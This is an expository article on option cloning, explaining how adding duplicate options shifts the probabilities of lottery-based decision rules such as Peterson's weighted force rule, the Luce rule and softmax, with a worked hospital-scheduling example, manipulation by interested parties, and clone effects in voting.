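# Option cloning: how adding near-duplicate options changes what a probabilistic decision rule chooses

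## Rules that choose by lottery, and what counts as a copy of an option

Option cloning means adding duplicates or near-duplicates of an option to the list from which a decision rule chooses. It affects rules that choose by lottery, which assign a probability to each entry on the list and have the agent draw one entry at random according to those probabilities. Under many such rules, listing an act more times makes it more likely to be chosen, even though its consequences and the agent's aims stay the same. Economists found this effect in models of consumer choice, and voting theorists found a related one in elections with several similar candidates.

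An *option* is one entry on the *menu*, the full list of options. A *kind of act* is a group of options that differ only in ways that do not matter to the decision. Each option in the group is a *variant*, and the *kind probability* is the sum of the variants' probabilities. Suppose a menu contains "take the nine o'clock train, front carriage" and "take the nine o'clock train, rear carriage", and the carriage does not matter to the decision. The two options are variants of one kind of act, and its kind probability is the chance that the agent takes the nine o'clock train.

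### Why choose by lottery at all

A lottery is unnecessary when one option is best by every standard that matters, so the case for drawing lots begins with choices where the standards conflict. In his 2013 book *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, the philosopher Martin Peterson compares an outcome in which Alice has 100 units of well-being and Bob has 50 with an outcome in which each has 60. The first has more total well-being (150 units against 120), while the second is perfectly equal. Peterson holds that an act's rightness depends on several irreducible "moral aspects" of its consequences, including well-being, equality and risk, and that no precise exchange rate connects all of them. On his view, when the aspects conflict, each act is right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

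*Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness* (Andrić and Tanyi, 2015) presents Peterson's main argument that a plain verdict of "right" would involve a "deontic leap", meaning that it would fail to reflect a consideration that bears on the act. Peterson compares ethics with football, where a team that loses by three goals to one gets nothing for its goal. In ethics, he thinks, the final verdict has to reflect every relevant consideration.

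A lottery extends this idea from verdicts about acts to the acts themselves. If an agent always does what the weightier reasons support, the lighter reasons will never affect what happens, even over a thousand similar cases. If the agent instead draws with unequal chances, the lighter reasons have a real chance of deciding the act on each occasion, and sometimes they do. Peterson gives the example of two campus canteens, each better than the other in some respect. Someone who eats on campus 200 days a year and gives due weight to the advantages of both will visit each about 100 times.

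Andrić and Tanyi are not persuaded by the argument from deontic leaps. They reply that one can call an act right all things considered and still say that it is wrong as far as equality is concerned, so no information is lost. But they also note that Peterson's lottery does not depend on his view of rightness. Its inputs are judgements about single aspects, which people who think every act is simply right or simply wrong can also make. The problem with copies is therefore not limited to philosophers who believe in degrees of rightness.

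### The weighted force rule

The lottery in Peterson's 2013 book is the *weighted force rule*. It needs two numbers for each act and each moral aspect. The *degree* is how right the act is with respect to that aspect, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *strength* is how much value is at stake: other things equal, rescuing two people has twice the strength of rescuing one, even if each rescue is entirely right in its own circumstances. An act's *moral force* is the sum, over all aspects, of degree times strength. With k aspects,

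F(a) = d₁(a) × s₁(a) + d₂(a) × s₂(a) + … + dₖ(a) × sₖ(a).

The agent then performs each act with a probability proportional to its force. On a menu of n options,

p(a) = F(a) / (F(a₁) + F(a₂) + … + F(aₙ)).

The denominator has one term for each entry on the menu, so an option listed twice adds its weight twice.

Portmore (2016), in *M. Peterson, The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, explains that Peterson's morally motivated agent must perform acts that are entirely right and avoid acts that are entirely wrong. The agent randomises only when every available act is somewhat right and somewhat wrong, and then every act gets some chance, which Portmore finds absurd. He imagines three acts. The first gives Alice a million units of well-being and Bob minus 100, the second gives Alice 999,999 and Bob 999,997, and the third gives each of them one unit. The second act looks plainly right. Yet the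 third is best for equality and the first is best for Alice, so Peterson's agent must give both a non-zero probability. Defenders of the rule can answer that these probabilities may be tiny. That answer is weaker if someone can add options, because enough tiny probabilities add up to a large one.

In *M. Peterson, The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, Bader (2014) objects that an agent who randomises between options that are not comparable risks a loss with no chance of gain, and could avoid that loss by staying with the status quo. According to Bader, Peterson replies in the book that this kind of argument would also count against standard expected utility theory, since an agent who follows that theory through infinitely many gambles is certain to lose everything.

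Bader also objects to the scale Peterson uses. To add up forces, Peterson has to put degrees of rightness from different aspects on a common scale, so he normalises each to run from 0 to 1. Bader suspects that if one can do this for rightness, one can also do it for the underlying values, in which case they are hardly irreducible. The scale also matters for cloning, because if the best and worst options on the menu fix its ends, a new option can shift the degrees of all the others. An exact duplicate introduces no new best or worst, so it leaves the existing forces unchanged and only adds a term to the sum.

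### The probabilistic criterion and its four rivals

Ten years later, in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), Peterson separated degrees of rightness from consequentialism. His gradualist hypothesis is that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, and that our moral language should have words for this. He then compares five answers to the question of what a morally conscientious agent should do when every available act is like this.

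- **Probabilistic criterion** (Peterson's own): an act that is neither entirely right nor entirely wrong is rationally permissible if and only if the agent chooses it at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness.
- **Maximizing criterion:** an act is permissible if and only if no alternative is right to a higher degree.
- **Liberal criterion:** every act that is not entirely wrong is permissible.
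- **Threshold criterion:** an act is permissible just in case it is not more wrong than right.
- **Gappy criterion:** if an act is neither right nor wrong without qualification, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is permissible.

Domosławski (2024), in *Peterson, Martin. Ethics in the Gray Area*, illustrates the probabilistic criterion with one act that is right to degree 0.6 and another that is right to degree 0.4. The agent should perform the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. These degrees add up to one, but in general they need not. Peterson has suggested degrees of roughly 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 for three acts in one choice, and no lottery can use those numbers as its probabilities because they add up to more than one. The word "reflects" allows several repairs. The obvious one is to divide each degree by the total, which gives 9/19, 5/19 and 5/19 here.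 The criterion then works like the weighted force rule, with degrees instead of forces, and is equally vulnerable to copies.

The maximizing criterion, as Domosławski points out, depends only on the order of the options, while the probabilistic criterion also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Under maximizing, a copy of the top option ties with it for first place, and a copy of a losing option also loses. A duplicate also gets the same verdict as the original under the liberal and threshold criteria. Copying cannot make a forbidden kind of act permissible under any of these three criteria.

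Immunity to copies is not enough to justify maximizing, but Domosławski gives another argument for it. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets on a die. One pays a dollar on a five or a six, and the other pays a dollar on any number from one to four. Always taking the second bet earns 2/3 of a dollar on average. Choosing the bets with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, in proportion to their value, earns an average of only 5/9 of a dollar.

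Peterson's defence relies on a case of sequential choice. Suppose an agent can save a child by using one person as a means (right to degree 0.99) or by using two people (0.98), and only the 0.98 act puts the agent in a position to save further children. A maximizer picks the 0.99 act and never reaches the other children. Domosławski replies that the degrees should have reflected the later children's well-being from the start. This seems right, because an agent who knows what the 0.98 act makes possible misdescribes it by leaving that out. Philosophers still dispute the larger project. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory*, criticises a version in which Peterson combines degrees of rightness with the claim that both consequences and deontological concerns make acts right or wrong.

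### Three general formulas

Peterson's lotteries belong to a family that is much older than his books. The *Luce rule*, which bears the name of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, gives each option its own fixed positive weight w and sets

p(a) = w(a) / (w(a₁) + … + w(aₙ)).

The weighted force rule is a Luce rule as long as every force is positive and stays the same when the menu changes. Exact duplicates meet the second condition, for the reason given above.

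*Softmax* is the Luce rule whose weights are exponentials of utility u divided by a positive number T, the temperature:

p(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / (exp(u(a₁)/T) + … + exp(u(aₙ)/T)).

The temperature controls how strongly the lottery favours the better options. With utilities of 6 and 4, the better option gets a probability of about 0.88 at a temperature of 1, about 0.73 at a temperature of 2, and 0.55 at a temperature of 10. As the temperature approaches zero, softmax approaches a rule that always picks the best option.

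*Uniform choice among permissible acts* is the simplest of the three. If m options on the menu are permissible, then

p(a) = 1/m for each permissible option, and 0 for every other option.

An agent who accepts the liberal or the threshold criterion will often face several permissible acts and may well use this rule to choose among them. The number of entries then matters again, even though the criterion itself does not depend on it. The same is true for a maximizer whose best options are tied.

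### A hospital example

A hospital's scheduling assistant is a program that decides which patient a doctor sees next. Its two objectives, medical need and time spent waiting, conflict. Option A is to treat the sickest patient first, and option B is to treat the patient who has waited longest. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that A is entirely right about need and entirely wrong about waiting, that B is the reverse, and that need has strength 6 and waiting has strength 4.

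| Option | Degree on need (strength 6) | Degree on waiting (strength 4) | Moral force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sickest first | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B: longest-waiting first | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The weighted force rule gives A a probability of 6/10 and B a probability of 4/10. Portmore doubts that people can control whether they perform an act with probability 0.1 or 0.11, but a program with a random number generator can. One might still object to lotteries in a hospital on other grounds, though the example depends only on the arithmetic. Peterson himself excludes lotteries from the courtroom, where he wants judges to follow precedent and treat like cases alike, and a hospital queue may be more like a court than a canteen.

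Suppose that the sickest patient needs the one room with a heart monitor, while the longest-waiting patient can go into any of three identical ordinary rooms. The software that prepares the menu writes one entry for each possible pairing of patient and room, so A appears once and B appears three times, each time with force 4. The total force is 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18. Each entry for B has a probability of 4/18, and the kind probability of "longest-waiting first" is 12/18, or two thirds. The sickest patient's chance has dropped from 0.6 to one third, although nobody intended this or revised a judgement about need or waiting.

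An added option can lower A's probability for a good reason. Suppose that instead of the extra rooms, the hospital adds a real compromise, C, in which a nurse stabilises the sickest patient while the doctor starts with the other one. If C is right to degree 0.7 on both objectives, its force is 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 7, the total is 17, and A's probability falls to 6/17, or about 0.35. This fall is nearly as large as the one the three rooms caused, but it is justified because C serves the two objectives in a way that neither A nor B does. To object to the rooms, we must be able to say that they add nothing, and that requires knowing what a copy is.

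### Duplicates and clones

In choice theory, a *duplicate* is an option that matches another in every respect that counts for the rule or its objectives. The three entries for B are duplicates because they have the same degree and the same strength on both objectives. Swapping one for another, on any menu, would make no difference to any objective. A *near-duplicate* differs slightly in some respect that counts, as when one of the rooms is a little further down the corridor and adds a minute to the wait.

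Voting theorists use a looser notion, the *clone set*, which is a set of options that every voter ranks next to one another, with no outside option between them. The definition also covers conflicting objectives if we treat each objective as a voter who ranks the menu. Suppose that one of the ordinary rooms takes half an hour to heat, which is bad for the patient's health and prolongs the wait. Ranked by need, the order is A, then B in a warm room, then B in the cold room. Ranked by waiting, the order is B in a warm room, then B in the cold room, then A. The two versions of B are adjacent in both rankings, so they form a clone set, but they are not duplicates because the cold room is worse on both objectives.

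Clones can differ greatly in quality. If a menu's options are to rescue a hundred people, two people or nobody, and every voter ranks them in that order, the two rescues are a clone set, even though one saves fifty times as many lives. If someone adds the option of rescuing fifty people, which every voter ranks between those two, the original pair is no longer a clone set. Whether options are clones therefore depends on what else is on the menu, while duplicates stay duplicates whatever is added.

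Near-duplicates can fail to be clones for the same reason. If the room down the corridor adds a minute to the wait, and an unrelated option's wait is half a minute longer than the nearer room's, then the waiting objective ranks the unrelated option between the two versions of B. This only has to happen in one ranking for the two versions not to count as clones. A guarantee that covers clone sets may therefore give no protection against almost exact copies.

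All of these definitions assume a settled view of what matters to the decision. Bader similarly argues that any collection of moral aspects can be combined into one complex aspect with the same outputs, so Peterson needs to give a privileged way of counting them. The same problem arises in counting the options on a menu, but Bader, Portmore and Domosławski don't address it in their reviews of the two books. The weighted force rule has enough information to identify at least exact duplicates. Its inputs show that the three entries for B have the same degrees and strengths throughout, but the formula still adds up their forces.

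## Why added copies raise the probability of a kind of act

In the hospital example, three identical rooms raised the probability of "longest-waiting first" from 0.4 to two thirds. The same thing happens under every Luce rule, because each entry brings its full weight to the total whether or not it offers anything new. Suppose that a menu contains n copies of an option, each with weight w, and that the weights of all the other options add up to W. The kind probability is then

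P = nw / (nw + W).

The odds of the kind against everything else are nw to W, so doubling the number of copies doubles the odds. To find how many copies it takes to reach a probability p, we set nw / (nw + W) ≥ p and solve for n:

n ≥ pW / ((1 − p)w).

Option A (sickest first) has force 6 and each copy of option B (longest-waiting first) has force 4. For the copies of B to have a combined probability of at least 90 per cent, their number n must be at least 0.9 × 6 / (0.1 × 4) = 13.5, so 14 copies are enough.

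| Copies of B | Total force | Probability of each copy | Kind probability of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 14 | 62 | 0.065 | 0.903 | 0.097 |
| 149 | 602 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The early copies have the largest effect. The second raises B's kind probability by 17 percentage points, and the fourteenth raises it by less than one. No finite number of copies makes B certain. Each single copy also becomes less likely as the kind becomes more likely. With 14 copies on the menu, A is still the most likely single entry, so someone who checked the lottery entry by entry might not notice that the agent chooses B nine times in ten.

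Fourteen copies of B have the same effect as one entry with force 56. B would have that force if waiting time had strength 56 instead of 4, so adding the copies is equivalent to multiplying the strength of waiting time by fourteen.

The probabilities of the remaining options all fall by the same proportion. Suppose the menu also contains the compromise C, with force 7. With one copy of B, the probabilities of A and C are 6/17 and 7/17. With three copies they are 6/25 and 7/25, so each is 17/25 of its earlier value. If the software had copied all three options equally often, the probability of each kind of act would have stayed the same, because the number of copies would cancel out of the formula.

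### Copies as a bonus to utility

For softmax, we can express the effect in units of utility. An option with utility u has weight exp(u/T), and n copies of it have the combined weight

n × exp(u/T) = exp(ln n) × exp(u/T) = exp((u + T ln n)/T).

Together, n copies of an option with utility u have the same weight as one option with utility u + T ln n, where T is the temperature. Listing an option n times therefore affects the other options exactly as raising its utility by T ln n would.

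A group of n copies is as likely to be chosen as a single option whose utility is higher by 5 when the bonus, T ln n, equals 5. At a temperature of 1, this requires e⁵, or about 148 copies. At a temperature of 2 it requires only about 12, and at 0.5 about 22,000. A low temperature therefore gives some protection, but the number of variants can also grow very quickly. Each independent yes-or-no detail added to an act's description doubles the number of variants and adds T ln 2, or about 0.69T, to the bonus. Eight such details produce 256 variants, which is more than enough to close a gap of 5 at a temperature of 1.

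An option with zero weight gains nothing from copies, since n × 0 is still 0. Under the weighted force rule, this protects the agent from choosing acts that are entirely wrong in every moral aspect. Softmax doesn't protect against these acts, because an exponential is always positive. Copies can also make an option with a very small weight likely to be chosen. If an option has weight 0.01 and the other options' weights total 10, its probability is about one in a thousand, but a thousand copies of it have a combined probability of one half.

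### Two assumptions that produce the effect

The effect follows from two assumptions about the probabilities, however the rule arrives at its weights. The first is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. The second is that indistinguishable options have equal weight, so swapping one for the other does not change the lottery.

The assumption of fixed ratios is a form of Luce's choice axiom. Let M be a menu, S a shorter menu drawn from it, and a an option in S. The axiom requires that

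p(a from M) = p(a from S) × p(some option in S from M).

In words, the probability of drawing a from the whole menu is the probability that the draw falls within S, multiplied by the probability of drawing a when only S is available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that this rule is equivalent to fixed ratios if we exclude pairs in which both options have probability zero.

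The proof of the cloning effect has three steps. The first menu contains A and one entry for B, both with positive probability, and r is the ratio p(B)/p(A). The second menu adds B′, which is indistinguishable from B.

1. Since ratios are fixed, p(B)/p(A) is still r on the longer menu.
2. On a menu with only A and B′, the ratio p(B′)/p(A) is also r, because B′ is indistinguishable from B. Since ratios are fixed, it is still r on the longer menu.
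3. The probabilities add up to one, so p(A) × (1 + r + r) = 1. Hence p(A) = 1/(1 + 2r), which is less than the original 1/(1 + r).

With n copies, the same steps give A a probability of 1/(1 + nr) and give the copies a kind probability of nr/(1 + nr). In the hospital example, r is 4/6, so three copies of B have a kind probability of 2/3, as before.

Neither assumption produces the effect alone. A rule could give B a fixed share of the probability and divide it equally among B's copies. This rule would treat indistinguishable options equally, but the ratio between A and any one copy would change as copies were added. A rule could also keep ratios fixed and give every copy after the first a weight of zero. The result would be absurd, because the agent would never use the second room even if the first were occupied and the second were just as good. Anyone who wants to add copies without raising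 B's total probability therefore has good reason to keep equal treatment and give up fixed ratios.

Giving up fixed ratios means giving up part of a plausible account of consistent choice. Luce described his axiom in 1977 as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this description by proving that a rule that may give some options zero probability satisfies the choice axiom if and only if it works in two stages. The agent first keeps only the best options according to some consistent ranking, then applies a Luce lottery to those that remain. Under such a rule, adding copies of an option raises the probability of that kind of act only if the option ties for best.

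The first stage would remove at least some of the acts that critics of Peterson find absurd. In Portmore's example, the act that gives Alice and Bob one unit each is worse for both than the act that gives them almost a million each, so any ranking that reflects this would exclude it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues similarly object that Luce's original model may permit the choice of dominated acts because it requires every option to have a positive probability.

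Copies still matter in the second stage, and the reason is easiest to see when options are removed. Suppose the hospital's menu contains A, with probability 6/18, and B in each of three rooms, with probability 4/18 each. If two of the rooms close, they free a probability of 8/18. The choice axiom divides this between A and the open room in the ratio of 6 to 4, so more than half goes to A. But whenever the lottery would have picked a closed room, the open room would have done just as well, which suggests that all the freed probability should go to B in the open room. The cloning effect is the same process in reverse, so when the rooms reopen, they take most of their probability from A.

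### Buses, trains and the independence condition

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example used a Debussy quartet and one Beethoven symphony under two different conductors (Blavatskyy 2024, *Debreu's choice model*), but most later writers use vehicles. A traveller chooses between a yellow bus, a red bus and a train, and is equally likely to choose either option in any pair. If the ratios between these probabilities stay fixed when all three are available, the traveller must choose each with probability one third. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of buses would presumably still take the train about half the time and divide the other half between the buses.

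Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with three buses. The traveller tends to prefer a bus, choosing any one bus over the train with probability 0.6. When all four options are available, the train keeps its probability of 0.4 and each bus has 0.2. A Luce rule that agrees with the pairwise choices would give the three buses a combined probability of 9/11, or about 0.82, and the train about 0.18.

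Debreu's example is about how people choose, so one could accept it and still want an agent to follow the Luce rule. But one would need a reason why painting a bus red should affect how often the agent takes the train, and such a reason is hard to think of if colour does not matter to any of the agent's objectives.

If colour does matter, the buses are not duplicates. Gul and colleagues therefore define duplicates by their role in choice rather than their physical features. Two options are duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. Under a Luce rule, however, this definition cannot distinguish copies from other options of equal weight. The rule uses only one number, the weight, for each option, so a second bus and an equally attractive ferry would both count as duplicates of the first bus.

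One might hope for a different rule that keeps the spirit of Luce's axiom and avoids its problem with copies. Gul and colleagues show how little room there is for one. They begin with a condition called independence, which compares two sets of options, X and Y, alongside the same companions:

if p(X from X and C) ≥ p(Y from Y and C), then p(X from X and D) ≥ p(Y from Y and D).

Here C and D are any two non-empty sets of options that do not overlap with X or Y. If the agent is at least as likely to choose from X as from Y when the competition is C, the condition requires the same to hold when the competition is D. This looks like a modest consistency requirement, and it does not involve ratios.

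A traveller who is indifferent to colour violates the condition that the ranking of two options, each offered separately against the same competitors, should not depend on what those competitors are. When the only competitor is a red bus, the traveller takes a yellow bus half the time and a train 40 per cent of the time. When the competitors are a red bus and a blue bus, the traveller takes the yellow bus only a third of the time but still takes the train 40 per cent of the time. The ranking reverses because the yellow bus, unlike the train, resembles the competitors.

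Gul and colleagues prove that in a "rich" setting, a choice rule satisfies independence if and only if it is a Luce rule. A setting is rich if, for any set of options and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are competing options that give the set that probability, and these competitors can be found outside any other given set. Richness and independence together ensure that every option has a positive probability. Richness is an idealisation, since no real menu generator offers such variety. On a small, fixed collection of options, other rules may satisfy independence, but Gul and colleagues regard this as an accident of having too few comparisons. They also show how to enrich a sparse setting by adding lotteries over the original options.

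Adding copies of an option can therefore raise the probability of that kind of act under any rule that satisfies independence in a rich setting and treats indistinguishable options equally. Gul and colleagues respond by restricting independence to sets of options that share no relevant attributes. This leads to their "attribute rule", in which the agent first draws an attribute and then an option that has it.

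### Copies as extra draws

A second interpretation of the Luce rule shows where the additional probability comes from. In a random utility model, the agent scores each option by adding random noise to its utility, then chooses the option with the highest score. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this type in 1927, with normally distributed noise. Holman and Marley later showed that the model gives the Luce rule if the noise is independent across options and follows a double exponential (Gumbel) distribution. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) proved that no other independent and identically distributed noise gives the Luce rule on menus of two and three options.

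For softmax with temperature T, the probability that the noise is at most x is exp(−exp(−x/T)). If the menu contains n copies with independent noise, the probability that all n draws are at most x is this expression raised to the power n:

exp(−n × exp(−x/T)) = exp(−exp(−(x − T ln n)/T)).

The highest of the n draws therefore has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by T ln n, which is the utility bonus described earlier. The bonus arises because each copy gives the kind another chance at a high draw, and only the copy with the highest draw has to beat the options outside the kind.

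Perfectly correlated noise removes the gain. If all copies share one noise draw, they have the same score, so adding copies doesn't raise the highest score. Suppose a train and two buses are equally attractive. With independent noise, each is equally likely to be chosen, so adding the second bus lowers the train's probability from one half to one third. If the buses share their noise, the train's probability stays at one half. Partial correlation gives a result in between, which is why economists use models such as nested logit, where options in the same group can have correlated noise.

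Whether the noise should be independent depends on what it represents. Suppose the three hospital rooms differ in ways the software cannot observe, and the noise stands for what the doctor will discover on arrival. Three rooms then offer a better chance that at least one is excellent, so it makes sense for the kind probability to rise. But if the rooms are known to be identical, any difference between their scores is error, and taking the highest score only selects the room whose score is most overestimated.

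The effect of adding copies also depends on the distribution of the noise. Yellott imagines someone who chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then faces the same choice with k identical servings of each. It seems natural that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. He proves that a model with independent noise keeps the probabilities the same for every k and every set of utilities only if the noise is double exponential. If the noise stays within a finite range, increasing k eventually makes the option with the highest utility certain to be chosen.

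The difference can be large. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and one option's utility is 0.2 higher than the other's. With one entry each, the better option is chosen with probability 0.68. With ten entries each, that rises to about 0.95. If only the worse option is copied, its kind probability rises from 0.32 but can never exceed 0.8, because the better option is always chosen when its own noise is above 0.8. Under double exponential noise, enough copies can bring any option's kind probability as close to 1 as one likes.

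### Uniform choice and weights that depend on the menu

An agent who chooses uniformly among permissible acts uses a Luce lottery in which every permissible option has the same weight. If there are n copies of one permissible act and m other permissible options, the kind probability of that act is n/(n + m). In the hospital example, an agent who considers both A and B permissible chooses each with probability 1/2. With three rooms for B, the kind probability of B is 3/4, and with nine it is 9/10.

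This is fewer than the 14 copies needed to reach 90 per cent under the weighted force rule. B's smaller force no longer lowers its probability, because the rule ignores all differences among permissible acts. A barely permissible act therefore gains as much probability from each copy as the best act on the menu. Impermissible acts gain nothing from being copied, so only the list of permissible acts keeps bad options from being chosen.

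All these formulas assume that adding an option leaves the weights of the existing options unchanged. Those weights can change if the best and worst options on the menu set the ends of the scale, and an inferior variant can then raise the probability of its kind of act more than an exact copy would.

Suppose the hospital measures waiting by how many more minutes the longest-waiting patient must wait, and rescales the result so that the best option on the menu has degree 1 and the worst has degree 0. This patient waits 0 more minutes under B and 60 under A, so the degrees are 1 and 0 as before. If the hospital then adds A′, which treats the sickest patient first and is just as good for that patient as A, but wastes time and makes the other patient wait 120 minutes, A′ becomes the worst option on waiting and A's degree rises from 0 to 0.5. The forces are now 6 + 2 = 8 for A, 6 for A′ and 4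 for B, which gives "sickest first" a kind probability of 14/18, or about 0.78. An exact copy of A would have given it 12/16, or 0.75. The wasteful variant has a larger effect because it also raises A's degree on waiting.

A new option can remove an old one from the lottery. In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan studies rules in which the agent first draws up a shortlist and then applies a Luce lottery to it. In one version, an option drops out if another option's weight exceeds its own by more than a fixed proportion. Suppose this proportion is 50 per cent and the menu contains two options with weights 7 and 5. Both make the shortlist, and the first has a probability of 7/12, or about 0.58. Adding an exact copy of the first option raises the probability of choosing that kind of act to 14/19, or about 0.74. Adding a slightly better variant instead, with weight 7.6, raises it to 1, because 7.6 is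 more than one and a half times 5 and the option with weight 5 drops out.

Weights that depend on the menu can also cancel the cloning effect. If each of n copies has weight w/n instead of w, their combined weight is always w, and the probability of choosing that kind of act stays at w/(w + W). But this requires identifying which options are copies, and a Luce rule doesn't include that information.

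### Why clones lose under plurality voting

In elections, adding a similar candidate often has the opposite effect. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose the hospital's choice is decided this way, and we replace the strengths of the two objectives with six voters who care about need and four who care about waiting. With one entry for each option, A wins by six votes to four. If there are two identical rooms with heart monitors, A appears twice. If its supporters divide evenly between the two entries, each entry gets three votes and B wins with four.

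Under the weighted force rule, the second entry for A would have raised its kind probability from 6/10 to 12/16. The two rules differ because adding an option under the weighted force rule also adds force, while adding a candidate to a plurality vote does not add voters. Plurality voting also counts votes for each entry separately instead of totaling them by kind. The clones lose only if their supporters fail to coordinate, since A would still have won with five votes for one room and one for the other.

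The direction of the effect depends on the rule. Someone who wants A to win would add copies of B in a plurality election but copies of A under the weighted force rule. *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules* (Tideman, 1987) made resistance to clones a standard for judging elections, and voting theorists have since looked for rules under which neither tactic works.

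## Manipulation by an outside party who can add or divide options

If a hospital uses the weighted force rule, someone who controls its list of rooms can get it to treat the longest-waiting patients first without persuading anyone that waiting matters more. Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on waiting times fills in that list. The manager can't influence the two objectives, their strengths or the random draw, but can still change the result by adding, splitting or regrouping entries.

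An outside party can add options by declaring more rooms suitable for option B (longest-waiting first). It can also split an option by replacing its entry with finer descriptions, such as "longest-waiting first, door open" and "longest-waiting first, door closed". Each finer description keeps the full force of 4, because the door makes no difference to the patients.

Regrouping merges the entries that compete with the manipulator's preferred option. Suppose the menu lists option A (sickest first) in each of three rooms with heart monitors, and option B in each of three ordinary rooms. The total forces are 18 for A and 12 for B, so A has a probability of 0.6. If the manager merges A's entries into "sickest first, in any room with a monitor", A's force falls to 6 and its probability to one third. Merging also shortens the menu, so a check for suspiciously long menus would miss the change.

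### What copies are worth to one backer

How far a backer goes depends on what the outcome is worth and what a copy costs. The cost might be a listing fee, the work of preparing a room or the risk of getting caught. Suppose that B's backer gains 100 if the draw falls on any variant of B and nothing otherwise, that each entry for B costs 1, and that nobody adds entries for A, which has one entry with force 6. With n entries for B, the backer's expected net gain is

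G(n) = 100 × 4n/(4n + 6) − n.

| Entries for B | Kind probability of B | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 2 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 5 | 71.9 |
| 11 | 0.880 | 11 | 77.0 |
| 14 | 0.903 | 14 | 76.3 |
| 30 | 0.952 | 30 | 65.2 |

The backer does best with 11 entries, which give B a kind probability of 88 per cent. For a general formula, let V be the value of the outcome, c the cost of a copy, w the weight of each copy and W the total weight of everything else. If we treat the number of copies as continuous, the backer should stop where one more copy adds exactly its cost, VwW/(nw + W)² = c. Solving for n gives

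n = (√(VwW/c) − W)/w.

The value here is about 10.7, and comparing 10 with 11 confirms that 11 is better. The calculation assumes that the backer knows the weights and cares only about expected gain.

At the best n, the probability left for the other options is √(cW/(Vw)). Because of the square root, a hundredfold cut in the price of a copy reduces this probability only tenfold. If a copy costs 0.01 instead of 1, the backer lists 121 entries and A's probability drops from 12 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The second entry raises B's probability by 17 percentage points, so the backer gains by copying unless a copy costs at least about a sixth of what the whole outcome is worth, and few menus have a fee close to that for an extra entry.

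### When both sides copy

A's supporters may respond by adding copies of A. The situation is then a lottery contest, a model economists associate with Gordon Tullock, in which rivals buy tickets and each rival's chance of winning the prize equals its share of the tickets. Here the entries on the menu act as tickets, with each entry for A counting as 6 tickets and each entry for B as 4.

Suppose that A's backer also gains 100 from success and also pays 1 per entry. With m entries for A and n for B, A's kind probability is 6m/(6m + 4n). Neither backer wants to change the number of entries when one more would add exactly its cost:

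- for A's backer, 100 × 24n/(6m + 4n)² = 1;
- for B's backer, 100 × 24m/(6m + 4n)² = 1.

Both conditions can hold only if m = n. Substituting n for m in either one gives 24/n = 1, so each side lists 24 entries. The total forces are then 144 and 96, which give the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Together the two backers spend 48, nearly half the prize. A's backer has an expected net gain of 36 and B's has 16, compared with 59 and 39 if each had listed one entry.

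They could reach this outcome by responding to each other in turn. B's backer lists 11 entries, A's backer responds with 20, B's backer goes up to 25, A's backer settles on 24, and B's backer then comes down to 24 too. Both would benefit from agreeing to list one entry each, but B's backer could raise its expected gain from 39 to 77 by breaking the agreement.

Each side spends V × p × (1 − p) whatever a copy costs, where p is A's probability when each side has one entry. At a cost of 0.01 per entry, each backer lists 2,400 entries and still spends 24, and the hospital has to process a menu of 4,800 lines. If copies are free, neither side would ever stop adding them.

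The return to 0.6 and 0.4 also depends on both sides having equal costs and equal stakes. If B's entries cost half as much as A's, B's backer lists twice as many as A's backer, and B's probability rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. Unequal costs are more realistic in a hospital with many ordinary rooms and few heart monitors. The lottery then partly reflects how easily each kind of act can be varied, which has nothing to do with need or waiting. If no one speaks for the sickest patient, the one-sided calculation applies.

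### Clones in elections

In an election, the manipulator first has to work out whom to clone. Tideman, whose criterion for voting rules came up above, recalled doing this at age twelve. He was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes against 12 and 11. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) retell the story in *Cloning in Elections* and study cloning from a campaign manager's point of view, as a tool that has a price.

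In this model, the manipulator replaces candidates with blocks of clones, and every voter ranks each block where the original candidate stood. The manipulator cannot control the order within a block, so each voter is assumed to order the clones at random, independently of other voters, with every order equally likely. A manipulation is "q-successful" if the manipulator's preferred candidate was not already winning and one of its clones wins with probability at least q, where a tie for first place counts as a win. Each clone can have its own price, and the manipulator has a budget.

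A later version of the paper, *Cloning in Elections* (2014), works out what this manager can achieve under seven voting rules. Under plurality, the manager can help any candidate whom at least one voter ranks first, by cloning the stronger rivals enough times to split their support. In the hospital vote, which A wins by six to four, B's backer could replace A with three clones. If A's supporters choose among them at random, B wins outright with probability 0.70 and at least ties with probability 0.95, though no amount of cloning makes success certain.

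Under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate and the one with the fewest vetoes wins, success is always possible and can be guaranteed. If A has four vetoes and B has six, B loses. Splitting B into two copies reverses this, because the copies share the six vetoes and at least one of them gets three or fewer, which beats A's four.

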